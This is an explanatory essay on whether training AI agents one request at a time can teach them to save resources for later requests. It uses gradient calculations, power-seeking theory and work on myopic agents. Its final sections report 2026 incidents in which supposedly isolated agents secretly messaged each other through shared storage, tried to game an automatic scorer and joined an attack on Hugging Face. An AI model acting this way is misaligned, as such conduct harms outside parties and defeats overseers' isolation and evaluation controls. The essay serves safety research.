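# Can training on one request at a time teach an AI agent to save resources for later requests?

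## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it heavily on agents, which are language models that can run code, open files, browse and spend money as well as write text. Most of this training consists of bounded tasks, each with its own score. In use, however, an agent handles one request after another, often with the same disk, accounts and budget, so resources it saves on one request may help it with the next. Can training on one request at a time teach it to save resources on purpose? The question matters to AI safety because researchers in that field have long worried about agents gathering more resources than their task needs.

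Suppose a company gives a coding agent $20 of cloud credit and asks it to fix a failing test. The agent can rent a large machine and rerun the whole test suite after every edit, which uses up the credit. Or it can run only the few tests that touch the broken code and finish for $2, leaving $18. It could also leave behind a folder of downloaded packages that would save ten minutes on the next request, or an open cloud account that it was told to close. The next day, the same agent handles a different request from another user.

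Spending limits on agents are common. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced cap on what a single agent session can cost on Anthropic's platform. One reason for the cap is that a coding loop could retry an unreliable test all night. In the example, the next session can use whatever is left in the shared account, but it cannot use the unspent part of an earlier session's cap.

### Reinforcement learning on single requests

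Barber and Denain describe the basic procedure in an Epoch AI newsletter on training environments. The model gets a task and a set of permitted actions. It attempts the task, and a grader, such as a set of software tests or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Some common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

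The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a language-model agent, it is the model with its current weights, which turns input text into probabilities for what to do next. The return is the total reward that training credits to an action when it updates the policy. Textbooks often write it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward r₀ counts.

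An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as one unit. In per-request training, that unit is one request. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a recent example, a 35-billion-parameter agent for office-style work. An episode in its training can contain many separate stretches of activity, some by helper agents, but receives only one reward, for the outcome of the task. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as training on isolated tasks, each with a reward that depends on that task alone.

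Between episodes, training systems usually reset the environment, returning it to a starting condition. In the formal setup of *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), each episode draws a new starting state while the environment's rules stay the same. The agent still keeps a transcript of all its earlier episodes, so resetting the environment does not necessarily erase the agent's memory.

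Software agents are commonly reset by giving each task its own container, a sealed-off miniature computer system. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) proposes a lighter method that gives each task an isolated terminal session and a private directory. With either method, the agent cannot access a package folder it left behind in the previous task. If engineers instead attach a shared disk or a common account, the tasks have carried-over state, which is anything left in one episode that the agent can find in a later one.

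### Why saving would be useful

An agent that does not know what it will have to do next has a reason to keep resources, since money and computing time help with almost any job. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved something close to this. They work with finite Markov decision processes: models of an environment with a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest possible return under a given reward function. They define the power of a state s as

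POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function, V* is the best return obtainable from s under R, and E averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for merely being at s, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, if each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an agent permanently stuck in one state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

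The theorem on keeping options open concerns an agent that must choose between going left and going right. Suppose that everything the agent could do after going left has a match after going right, and that going right also allows more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes right better. So across all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, right is optimal at least as often as left. The coding agent is in a similar position, because with $18 it can do everything it could do with nothing, and more.

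The argument requires an agent whose objective includes rewards after the fork. At γ = 0, optimal policies choose the largest reward at the next step. Turner and colleagues point out that left and right are then equally likely to be optimal in their example, if the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution. This condition is central to per-request training because spare credit has option value to an agent only if the tasks it would pay for count in that agent's objective. If the objective ends with today's request, the $18 is worth nothing to the agent.

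The proofs also cover only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. In their discussion, they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, keeping options open leads to accumulating resources. The theorem therefore describes what a far-sighted optimiser would tend to do, but it is no reason to think that training on single requests produces one.

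### Three behaviours that leave resources over

Finding $18 in the account is weak evidence that the agent was saving it for tomorrow. The agent may have been saving for later steps of the same request. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that gives a model an advisory allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, for a whole task and shows it a running countdown. In the worked example, a model has 100,000 tokens for a security audit of some code. It uses 5,000, then 6,800, then 7,200 on the final report, and stops with about 81,000 unused. A model that reads fewer files early on to make sure it has tokens for the report is economising, but it does so for the benefit of the same task. Similarly, an agent whose grader deducts points for cost learns to finish for $2 because that improves its score on the current request.

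An agent may also leave resources for later requests by accident. If it downloads packages to run a test and never deletes them, it leaves a useful cache without giving anything up. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and that the behaviour may "still occur incidentally". An agent with no reason to leave files for its successors may still leave them, because lacking that reason does not give it a reason to delete them.

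Saving across requests, or stockpiling, means giving something up or taking extra in one request so that a later request starts with more resources. The later benefit has to be part of the reason for the behaviour, either because the agent plans for it or because it led training to reinforce the habit. One could test for planned stockpiling by telling the agent that its account closes tonight. Planned stockpiling should then stop, while ordinary thrift would continue. Habitual stockpiling would probably continue too, so behaviour alone can't always distinguish it from thrift, and one also has to look at what the training rewarded.

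### Two meanings of "episode"

Per-request training treats each request as one episode, but this definition does not by itself show that training cannot reward anything beyond the request. Drawing that conclusion conflates two concepts that Joe Carlsmith separated in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.

His "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers have decided to call an episode and reward at its end. The "incentivized episode" is, roughly, the span of time after an action in which consequences can causally affect the training updates. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, this span can be at most six months, and it may be far shorter.

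The two often coincide, because developers tend to pick units with a reward at the end, a reset afterwards and no obvious way for one unit to affect another. But they can differ. In Carlsmith's illustration, an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call a day an episode. If training pushes the agent towards giving, a day is not the incentivized episode. His understanding is that plain policy-gradient training, which makes an action more likely in proportion to how far its return beat a baseline, pushes towards taking the single point. But he calls this understanding hazy, remains unsure after working through a case in a footnote, and recommends examining the details of each training process and running experiments.

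A short incentivized episode does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes that ends up wanting as many coins as possible for all time. Both goals can earn the same reward in the ten minutes, so training might not remove the longer one. But training updates cannot respond to coins collected after the episode, so the model cannot acquire the longer goal that way.

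Carlsmith introduced the incentivized episode as a unit for which we know "by definition" that training does not directly push the model to care about consequences beyond it. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post thought the concept confused, and argued that we know no such thing for any unit shorter than the whole of training. Developers could reward whatever behaviour best indicates that a model cares about what happens after some date. Training would then push directly for long-term concern, even though no update depended on anything after that date. The commenter suggested the name "incentivizing episode", because we know by definition only which events do the incentivizing, not what they incentivize.

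The objection seems right about the phrase "by definition", and Carlsmith nearly concedes it. He allows that a longer-term goal can sometimes earn more reward within the episode, such as when overseers reward actions that look good for a company's long-run profit, and he admits that a precise definition is tricky. The causal idea still holds as a way to identify which consequences affect the updates, but it doesn't settle what sort of agent those updates produce.

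### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between the incentives that exist for an agent and those it learns to act on. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, but a learning algorithm that gets no feedback on how its choices change the audience may behave as though the incentive did not exist.

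For the coding agent, an incentive to save is present if its account persists and saving raises its total score over many requests. The incentive is hidden if per-request training would never teach the agent to save, however long the training ran. An agent might also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of too little training or bad luck. It is therefore hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether the incentive is hidden, since an agent that spends everything may only be undertrained, and one that leaves credit may do so for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues dealt with the problem of undertraining by building environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive its algorithm revealed.

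### A running example

In a simplified version of the coding agent, requests arrive one after another, and in each the agent either saves one unit of a resource or saves nothing. Saving lowers the reward of the present request by c = 0.1 and raises the reward of the next by b = 0.3, after which the unit expires. Training can change only p, the probability that the policy saves. Compared with a request in which the agent inherits nothing and saves nothing, the reward changes as follows.

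| | Does not save now | Saves now |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits nothing | 0 | −0.1 |
| Inherits one unit | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Whatever the agent inherits, saving lowers the score of the present request by 0.1. Yet over a long run, an agent that always saves averages 0.2 more per request than one that never does. The incentive is therefore present if performance means the total over the run, and absent if it means the score of one request. A reset that empties the account removes the bottom row, and saving becomes a plain loss. (Krueger and colleagues tested learners on a game of the same shape, in which cooperating costs half a point now and brings one point at the next step.)

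The agent saves in one request and receives the 0.3 in the next, so the return for saving includes the 0.3 only if training adds up rewards across both requests.

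## What the gradient rewards when each request is sealed off

In the running example, saving resources improves results over many requests but lowers the score on the current one. Which effect influences training depends on how the update matches rewards with actions. For policy-gradient methods, we can work this out exactly.

### Which rewards multiply which actions

Let θ stand for the model's weights and τ for one complete episode, meaning a starting state s₀, then actions a₀, a₁ and so on, with the states that follow them. The quantity to increase is the expected reward,

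J(θ) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The probability of an episode is a product:

P(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

Here ρ is the probability of starting in s₀, π is the policy's probability of choosing an action, and T is the environment's probability of moving to a given next state. The weights appear only in the π factors. Since ∇P = P · ∇log P, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the ρ and T terms vanish on differentiation. This leaves

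∇J = E[ (∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …) · R(τ) ]

Each gradient ∇log π(a|s), known as the score function, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The update multiplies every such gradient in an episode by that episode's reward, R(τ). R(τ) does not include rewards that arrive in later episodes, so they do not multiply the gradient for any action in this one.

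Rewards from before an action also drop out of the average gradient, for a different reason. The probabilities of the available actions always sum to 1, so raising one lowers others, and the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The average is still zero after multiplying by any quantity that was fixed before the agent acted, such as rewards earlier in the episode or the episode's starting supplies. An action therefore gets no credit for them on average. For the same reason, training can subtract a baseline without biasing the update.

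The derivation treats ρ, the distribution of starting states, as fixed. With a persistent account this is false, because the chance of starting with credit depends on how often the policy saved before, and therefore on θ. Per-request training ignores that dependence.

### The gradient in the running example

Write the reward of request t as

R_t = 1 − c·a_t + b·a_{t−1}

where a_t is 1 if the agent saves and 0 if it does not, c = 0.1, b = 0.3, and the constant 1 is the reward for finishing the task. Let the policy have a single weight θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The push is then 1 − p when the agent saves and −p when it does not.

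The constant adds nothing to the expected gradient because the push averages to zero. The term b·a_{t−1} adds nothing either, because the previous request's choice was made before the current one. That leaves c, which is subtracted with probability p, when the push is 1 − p, so the expected gradient is −c·p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, this is −0.1 × 0.25 = −0.025.

One can check this by listing the four possible cases, which are equally likely at p = 0.5. The baseline is the average reward, 1.1.

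| Inherits a unit | Saves now | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Push | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.10 |
| Yes | No | 1.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |

The products average −0.025, but the long-run average reward is 1 + (b − c)·p, whose gradient is (b − c)·p(1 − p), or +0.05. Training therefore teaches the agent not to save, even though saving would increase its long-run average reward.

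If a saved unit were worth 300 to the next request instead of 0.3, the per-request gradient would still be −0.025, because per-request training never multiplies that benefit by the push of the action that produced it. This result doesn't depend on resetting the account between requests. In this calculation, the account persists and the next request receives the saved unit.

### Do well-supplied episodes reinforce the policy that supplied them?

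Carlsmith raises a doubt about this conclusion in a footnote. If the agent cannot tell whether an earlier request left it well supplied, its reward will tend to exceed expectations in the episodes where it is. Training that reinforces behaviour according to how far the reward exceeded expectations might therefore reinforce the policies that lead to those episodes, including their tendency to save.

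The table shows that this is partly right but fails overall. An agent that inherits a unit scores above the baseline whether or not it saves, so the update reinforces whichever it does. But it scores higher when it doesn't save, and that update makes saving less likely by twice as much as the other update makes it more likely.

The balance holds even when the agent saves most of the time, and so is usually saving when it gets lucky. At p = 0.9, the agent saves nine times as often as it refrains, but the push is 0.1 when it saves and 0.9 when it refrains, so the two cancel. The same holds for Carlsmith's daily choice between taking 1 point and giving away 10. With a one-weight policy that gives half the time, the average update towards giving is −0.25, and the 10 points do not affect it.

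At p = 0.5, half of the individual updates favour saving, because inherited supplies add noise. But the noise averages out. If p stayed at 0.5 for 900 requests, the updates would add up to −22.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.25. Algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task remove this noise altogether. If all the attempts start with the same inherited unit, each gains 0.3 and so does the group average, so subtracting the average cancels the gain.

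This reasoning assumes that training scales each update by the reward from its own request only, that the baseline does not depend on the action just taken, and that the actions come from the policy being updated. The conclusion fits what Krueger and colleagues found when they tested plain policy-gradient learners, but other kinds of learners can behave differently.

### Saving that costs reward, costs nothing or helps now

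The direction of training depends only on the sign of c, the effect of saving on the present request's reward.

If the coding agent rents a machine too small for the job to leave credit in the account, and fails more tests as a result, c is positive and training makes the habit rarer. This may be slow if the habit is strong, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the agent almost always saves and so rarely tries anything else. With c = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the average update takes about 1,080 requests to lower p from 99% to 50%, but only about 130 to lower it from 90% to 50%.

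Now suppose the grade is the same whether or not the agent leaves a folder of downloaded packages on the disk. Then c = 0, and the gradient is zero at every value of p, so a tidy or thrifty habit left over from pretraining can survive. In a real network, though, the same weights serve many behaviours, so updates meant for one may alter the habit. Saving that has no effect on reward is probably also less common than it looks. Writing a note for later takes tokens, and if training penalizes tokens or cuts off long attempts, the note slightly lowers the expected reward.

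The package folder might also speed up the agent's own tests later in the same request, in which case saving it raises the present reward. With c = −0.1, the gradient at p = 0.5 is +0.025, so training reinforces saving. Later requests also benefit, but that benefit doesn't affect the update. If the developers allowed only one test run per request, so that the folder no longer helped within the request, training would stop reinforcing saving, no matter how much the folder helped with the next request.

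### Why retraining can settle on the worst policy

The conflict between −0.025 and +0.05 is one case of a more general problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the thing they predict. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it brings about. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those same data. If repeated retraining on fresh data converges, it reaches a stable model, which may not be optimal.

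Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. A feature tilts the coin by an amount μ, and the forecast itself tilts it further, by ε times the forecast's strength θ. The stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable forecast and 0.33 for the optimal one. The optimal forecast overstates the tilt, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast. Retraining cannot reach the optimal forecast, because on any fixed set of coin flips, overstating the tilt only increases the error.

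For the saving agent, the inherited supplies play the role of the data. If the policy that stocked the account saved at rate q and the current policy saves at rate p, the average reward is 1 − 0.1p + 0.3q. Per-request training treats q as fixed when it adjusts p, although q later follows p. Never saving is the best response to every q, so it is the only stable policy. Once q matches p, never saving earns 1.0 per request, the least of any policy, while always saving earns 1.2.

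Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen even when the model's effect on the data is mild. In one version of their example, each round of retraining multiplies the model's parameter by 0.75, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and on towards 0. Each new model fits the previous model's data as well as possible. Yet with each round, the model's loss on its own data rises, from −0.25 towards 0, the highest value it can take.

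The convergence proof in *Performative Prediction* requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, and data that respond only weakly to the model. The saving example does not meet the first condition, because its reward is linear in p. When that condition fails, retraining can swing back and forth forever. Retraining settles in this example only because not saving is best whatever the agent inherits.

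*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the full gradient into the part that ordinary retraining follows and the part that comes from the model's effect on the data. In the saving example, these are −0.025 and +0.075, which add up to the long-run gradient of +0.05. The paper's algorithm estimates the second part by comparing the data that successive versions of the model produced. To train an agent to save this way, developers would need a similar record of how account balances changed as successive versions saved more or less.

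Researchers have since applied the distinction to reinforcement learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls a policy stable if no other policy does better in the environment the first one creates. The other policy "does not receive its own performative effect". If the current agent never saves, a policy that does save would therefore be evaluated with the empty account that agent left at the start of each request, so it would lose 0.1 by saving and never collect the 0.3.

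Chen and Huang (2025) report in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier methods they reviewed aimed only at stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed margin. Their method searches for the optimal policy directly and provably finds it under certain conditions on how strongly the environment responds. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derived a policy gradient that includes the policy's effect on its environment. So it is possible to train for the missing +0.075, but only with an algorithm designed for it or a return that covers both requests.

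### The boxed myopic agent

The gradient argument concerns what training reinforces. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead describes an agent that plans explicitly and whose objective stops at the end of the episode. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is theoretical. Nobody could run it, because it weighs a vast range of computable hypotheses about how the world works.

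The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. There is also a time limit.

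The agent chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It might be able to persuade the operator to do something outside, such as move money or seize control of a company. But the operator cannot do so until the door opens, and by then every reward for the episode is settled. Gaining power in the outside world therefore cannot increase the agent's reward, however capable the agent is.

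What the boxed agent says in one episode could affect the room it finds in the next, because the operator goes out and comes back in between. Cohen and colleagues include this influence in their causal links. The agent could in principle use it to be better supplied next time, but it has no reason to, because it maximises only the current episode's rewards. The coding agent with a persistent account is similar, except that its training ignores later rewards, whereas the boxed agent ignores them when it plans.

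Cohen and colleagues identify two gaps in this argument. First, because the agent has to learn how the world works, outside power must be useless not only in fact but also according to the agent's world-model, its internal account of what its actions lead to. Second, experience alone may not ensure this. The agent might suppose that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer contains, rather than the number the operator enters. It might then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later tampers with the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two hypotheses fit all of the agent's experience equally well.

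The remedy in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) is to make the agent favour world-models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and catch up on events afterwards, unless those events affect the current reward. In that case it has to keep track of them as well as the room, which should take more memory. The paper proves that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent will eventually plan only with models in which the current episode's reward does not depend on the agent's effects outside the room. It describes this as the agent learning a true fact about its situation.

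The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues observe that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. That supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it falls far short of testing the assumption. The proof also guarantees only that the agent eventually becomes safe, with no date by which this must happen.

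No line of code limits a language-model agent's aims to the current request, and its beliefs about what earns reward can be wrong. Suppose it expects graders to check the account balance, but they never do. If leaving credit in the account lowers its reward, training will make it leave credit less often, whatever it believes. But if leaving credit doesn't lower reward, training will provide no evidence against the belief, and the agent may keep acting on it.

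## When the environment persists between requests

Emptying the coding agent's account between requests did not change the gradient on saving. But an agent can learn to look for leftovers only if earlier requests leave some, and they often do, even in training systems that engineers meant to reset.

### What a reset can miss

At least five kinds of carried-over state can survive a reset:

- Reused containers. Starting a new container takes time, so a training system may run several tasks in the same one. The next task can then find any temporary file or running program that the clean-up missed.
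- Package caches. Containers often download software through a common service that keeps copies, so one task's downloads can speed up another's.
- Shared storage. A disk or file service attached to many containers keeps its contents when any one of them shuts down.
- Accounts. Credit balances, passwords and registrations with outside services don't live in the container, so replacing it does not affect them.
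- Public web pages. If an agent can cause a website to publish or store something, the training system has no way to undo it.

All of these can arise by accident, unlike the memory stores that some developers give agents on purpose.

A system can reset some of these and miss others. OpenAI describes an example in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident. Each run had its own container, but many containers downloaded software from the same internal package service, using the same login. Agents could also write to that service, so it worked as shared storage, though nobody had intended it to.

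In 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents' search queries had created lasting pages on commercial websites while the agents were taking BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. Agents in later runs came across those pages. The earlier agents were only looking for answers, so the pages are evidence that state carried over between runs, but not that the agents were saving resources for later.

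### Why finding pays and leaving does not

Suppose searching a shared disk lowers the coding agent's reward by 0.02, and finding something useful there raises it by 0.3. The penalty and the benefit fall in the same episode, so the return for searching includes both. Searching is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding something useful is above 0.02/0.3, or about 7%. If one disk in five holds something useful, searching gains 0.04 on average. For a policy that searches half the time, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.04, or +0.01.

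As before, the agent that left the useful thing gets none of the 0.3. A persistent environment therefore trains the agent to look for supplies but doesn't by itself train it to leave any.

Comparing several attempts at the same task cancels any benefit they all inherit, but it still rewards searching, because only the attempts that look for the supply can benefit from it. If one of eight attempts searches and finds the supply, it scores 1.28 while the others score 1.00. The average is 1.035, so the attempt that searched scores 0.245 above it.

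If training discourages leaving things for later agents, the supplies have to come from behaviour that doesn't lower an agent's own reward, or that raises it. An agent might download packages for its own tests, or write notes that it expects to need an hour later. Money is gone once one agent spends it, but any number of later agents can copy a file, so a few careless agents could keep many others rewarded for searching. If the leftovers ran out, searching would only lower reward, and training would discourage it too.

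Learning to search a disk for files could still make an agent more likely to leave files there, because the same weights control both behaviours. An agent that has often found useful files on a disk may come to treat the disk as a place where files belong. This would be a side effect of generalisation, since no update would have credited the agent for benefits to later episodes.

### When the saver helps its own comparison group

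Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is the group's average reward.

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight saves resources, which lowers its reward by 0.1, and the other seven do not. If the attempts run at the same time and share a disk, the supplies it saves can reach the attempts it is compared with.

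| Who benefits | Saver's reward | Group average | Saver's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the group | 0.9 | 0.9875 | −0.0875 |
| One other attempt gains 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.025 | −0.125 |
| All seven others gain 0.3 each | 0.9 | 1.25 | −0.35 |

The saver's own reward is the same in every row, but its advantage falls because its help raises the average. The calculation for single requests relied on the baseline not depending on the action just taken, but here it does.

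For a group of size G, the lone saver's advantage is −c(1 − 1/G) − B/G, where B is the total benefit to the rest of the group. Even when saving takes nothing from the saver's own reward (c = 0), helping the others lowers its advantage. With B = 0.3 and a group of eight, the advantage is −0.0375. Training in this setting therefore discourages leaving resources behind by accident as well as on purpose. The effect shrinks as the group grows, and with 64 attempts the same B lowers the saver's advantage by less than 0.005.

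An attempt that receives the 0.3 has an advantage of +0.275, so the update reinforces whatever the agent did in that attempt, including any search that led it to the supplies.

GRPO as usually defined also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. When a single attempt receives the whole 0.3, the saver falls further below the group's average reward, but the standard deviation grows proportionally more, so the saver's scaled advantage goes from about −2.65 to about −1.15. If the seven others share the 0.3 equally, it stays at about −2.65.

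### When others repay the favour in time

Ordinary per-episode reward can teach an agent to give if other agents return the favour before its own episode ends. Suppose one agent gives up 0.1 reward so that another gains 0.3, and the other does the same in return with probability q. The giver's expected gain is −0.1 + 0.3q, which is positive if q is more than one third. Training would then reinforce giving without any credit from later episodes.

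If the two agents are in the same group of eight, the giver's help still raises the average that the giver has to beat, so q must be above about 45%. When repayment is certain, both agents score 1.2 and the group averages 1.05, so each has an advantage of +0.15.

The help an agent gets back has to depend on its gift. If the other agents would have helped anyway, giving only leaves it worse off. The recipient also needs a reason to return the favour, because by then it already has its 0.3 and would lose 0.1 by helping. It may have one if it expects further exchanges, but an agent about to finish does not. So this kind of cooperation works best when episodes overlap long enough for several exchanges.

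The coding agent that handles one request at a time cannot benefit in this way. The agent handling tomorrow's request may spend the $18 left over from today's, but it can't return anything to an episode that has already ended. Reciprocity can explain why agents working at the same time stock a shared disk with files that may outlast them all, but not why an agent would save when only later episodes could benefit.

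### How notes spread during OpenAI's training runs

Similar conditions arose by accident in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in May and June for several research models. In many environments, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the shared package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

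The note was a request, so the agent that wrote it could benefit if an answer came before its episode ended. OpenAI found that agents in other training cases often wrote the first notes as memory for themselves, or to test how a system worked. Agents that came across the notes sometimes inferred that there were other agents they could collaborate with. An agent could write notes for any of these reasons without caring about later episodes.

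OpenAI concludes that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels, which could mean reading answers, asking for them or giving them. Its illustrative example is a message that gives the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. Reading an answer helps the reader directly, and asking for one helps if someone replies in time. An agent that gives an answer benefits only if it gets something in return, so the request alone could have earned the reward that reinforced the whole message.

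OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication during one of the training runs behind the model most involved in the July incident. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If training rewarded agents only for finding information, they would probably read and ask more, but not necessarily share more. Sharing could have increased because agents reciprocated, or because it took almost no effort.

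OpenAI favours another explanation. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool, in settings where collaboration helps. It believes the models generalised from this training to situations where the tool was switched off. Its evidence is a retrospective review of the agents' written reasoning, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. The review can show what the agents were thinking about when they shared data, but it is weaker evidence about which rewards produced the habit. A more direct test would be to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether the sharing still increased.

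### The July 2026 incident

In July, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity evaluation on several models, and supposedly isolated agents again began sharing information through common storage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

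Some of the agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Several crashed or ended their runs this way. Others passed on their notes as their runs were ending, and one handed its work to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This looks a lot like saving for a later episode, although the agent receiving the notes was already running.

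The agents must have had this tendency before the July evaluation, because an evaluation does not update a model's weights. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. This might explain why the agents followed one another's instructions, but Wijk and colleagues did not test it.

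A rival explanation is that the agents expected the shared work to help their own runs. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they would all benefit from a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved.

The agents' reasoning gives this explanation some support. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could get several labels. The systems labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or reciprocate. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

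Self-interest may explain even some of the apparent sacrifices. Coordinating agents often looked for volunteers with little budget left, and some volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway. If a pass is worth 1, an agent with a 2% chance of passing gives up at most 0.02 of expected reward by risking its run. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another cancelled a planned experiment because it judged the likely benefit too small to justify the risk to its own task.

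Expected benefit to an agent's own run is a good explanation of why agents searched, asked questions and joined in, but a much weaker one of why they left help behind. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared information freely, with no clear benefit to their own task, and noticed no free-riding, in which agents would take help and leave the general work to others. Explicit trades were a very small part of the activity, so direct bargaining cannot have sustained most of it. An agent may still have expected some return from an active board, but that cannot explain why it would hand over notes at the very end of a run or set up a message to be sent only after it had finished.

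This evidence has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that these systems made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences its behaviour.

### Wiping the storage and isolating the agents

OpenAI had already erased one message board before the attack. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in the package service. Engineers removed the shared login from new research work, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which incidentally deleted the messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the service again.

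The rebuild had removed the old messages, but the service still let agents leave new ones, and the models' weights had not changed. According to OpenAI, the agents that created the new board were running a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. If that training taught the model to look for other agents' notes, deleting the notes could not remove that behavior.

Containers sometimes restarted during the evaluation, and this smaller kind of reset failed in a similar way. A restart set an agent's own memory back to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues report that agents seem to have begun backing up their notes there to protect them from restarts. The restarts therefore gave an agent a reason to put information for its own use in shared storage, where other agents could read it.

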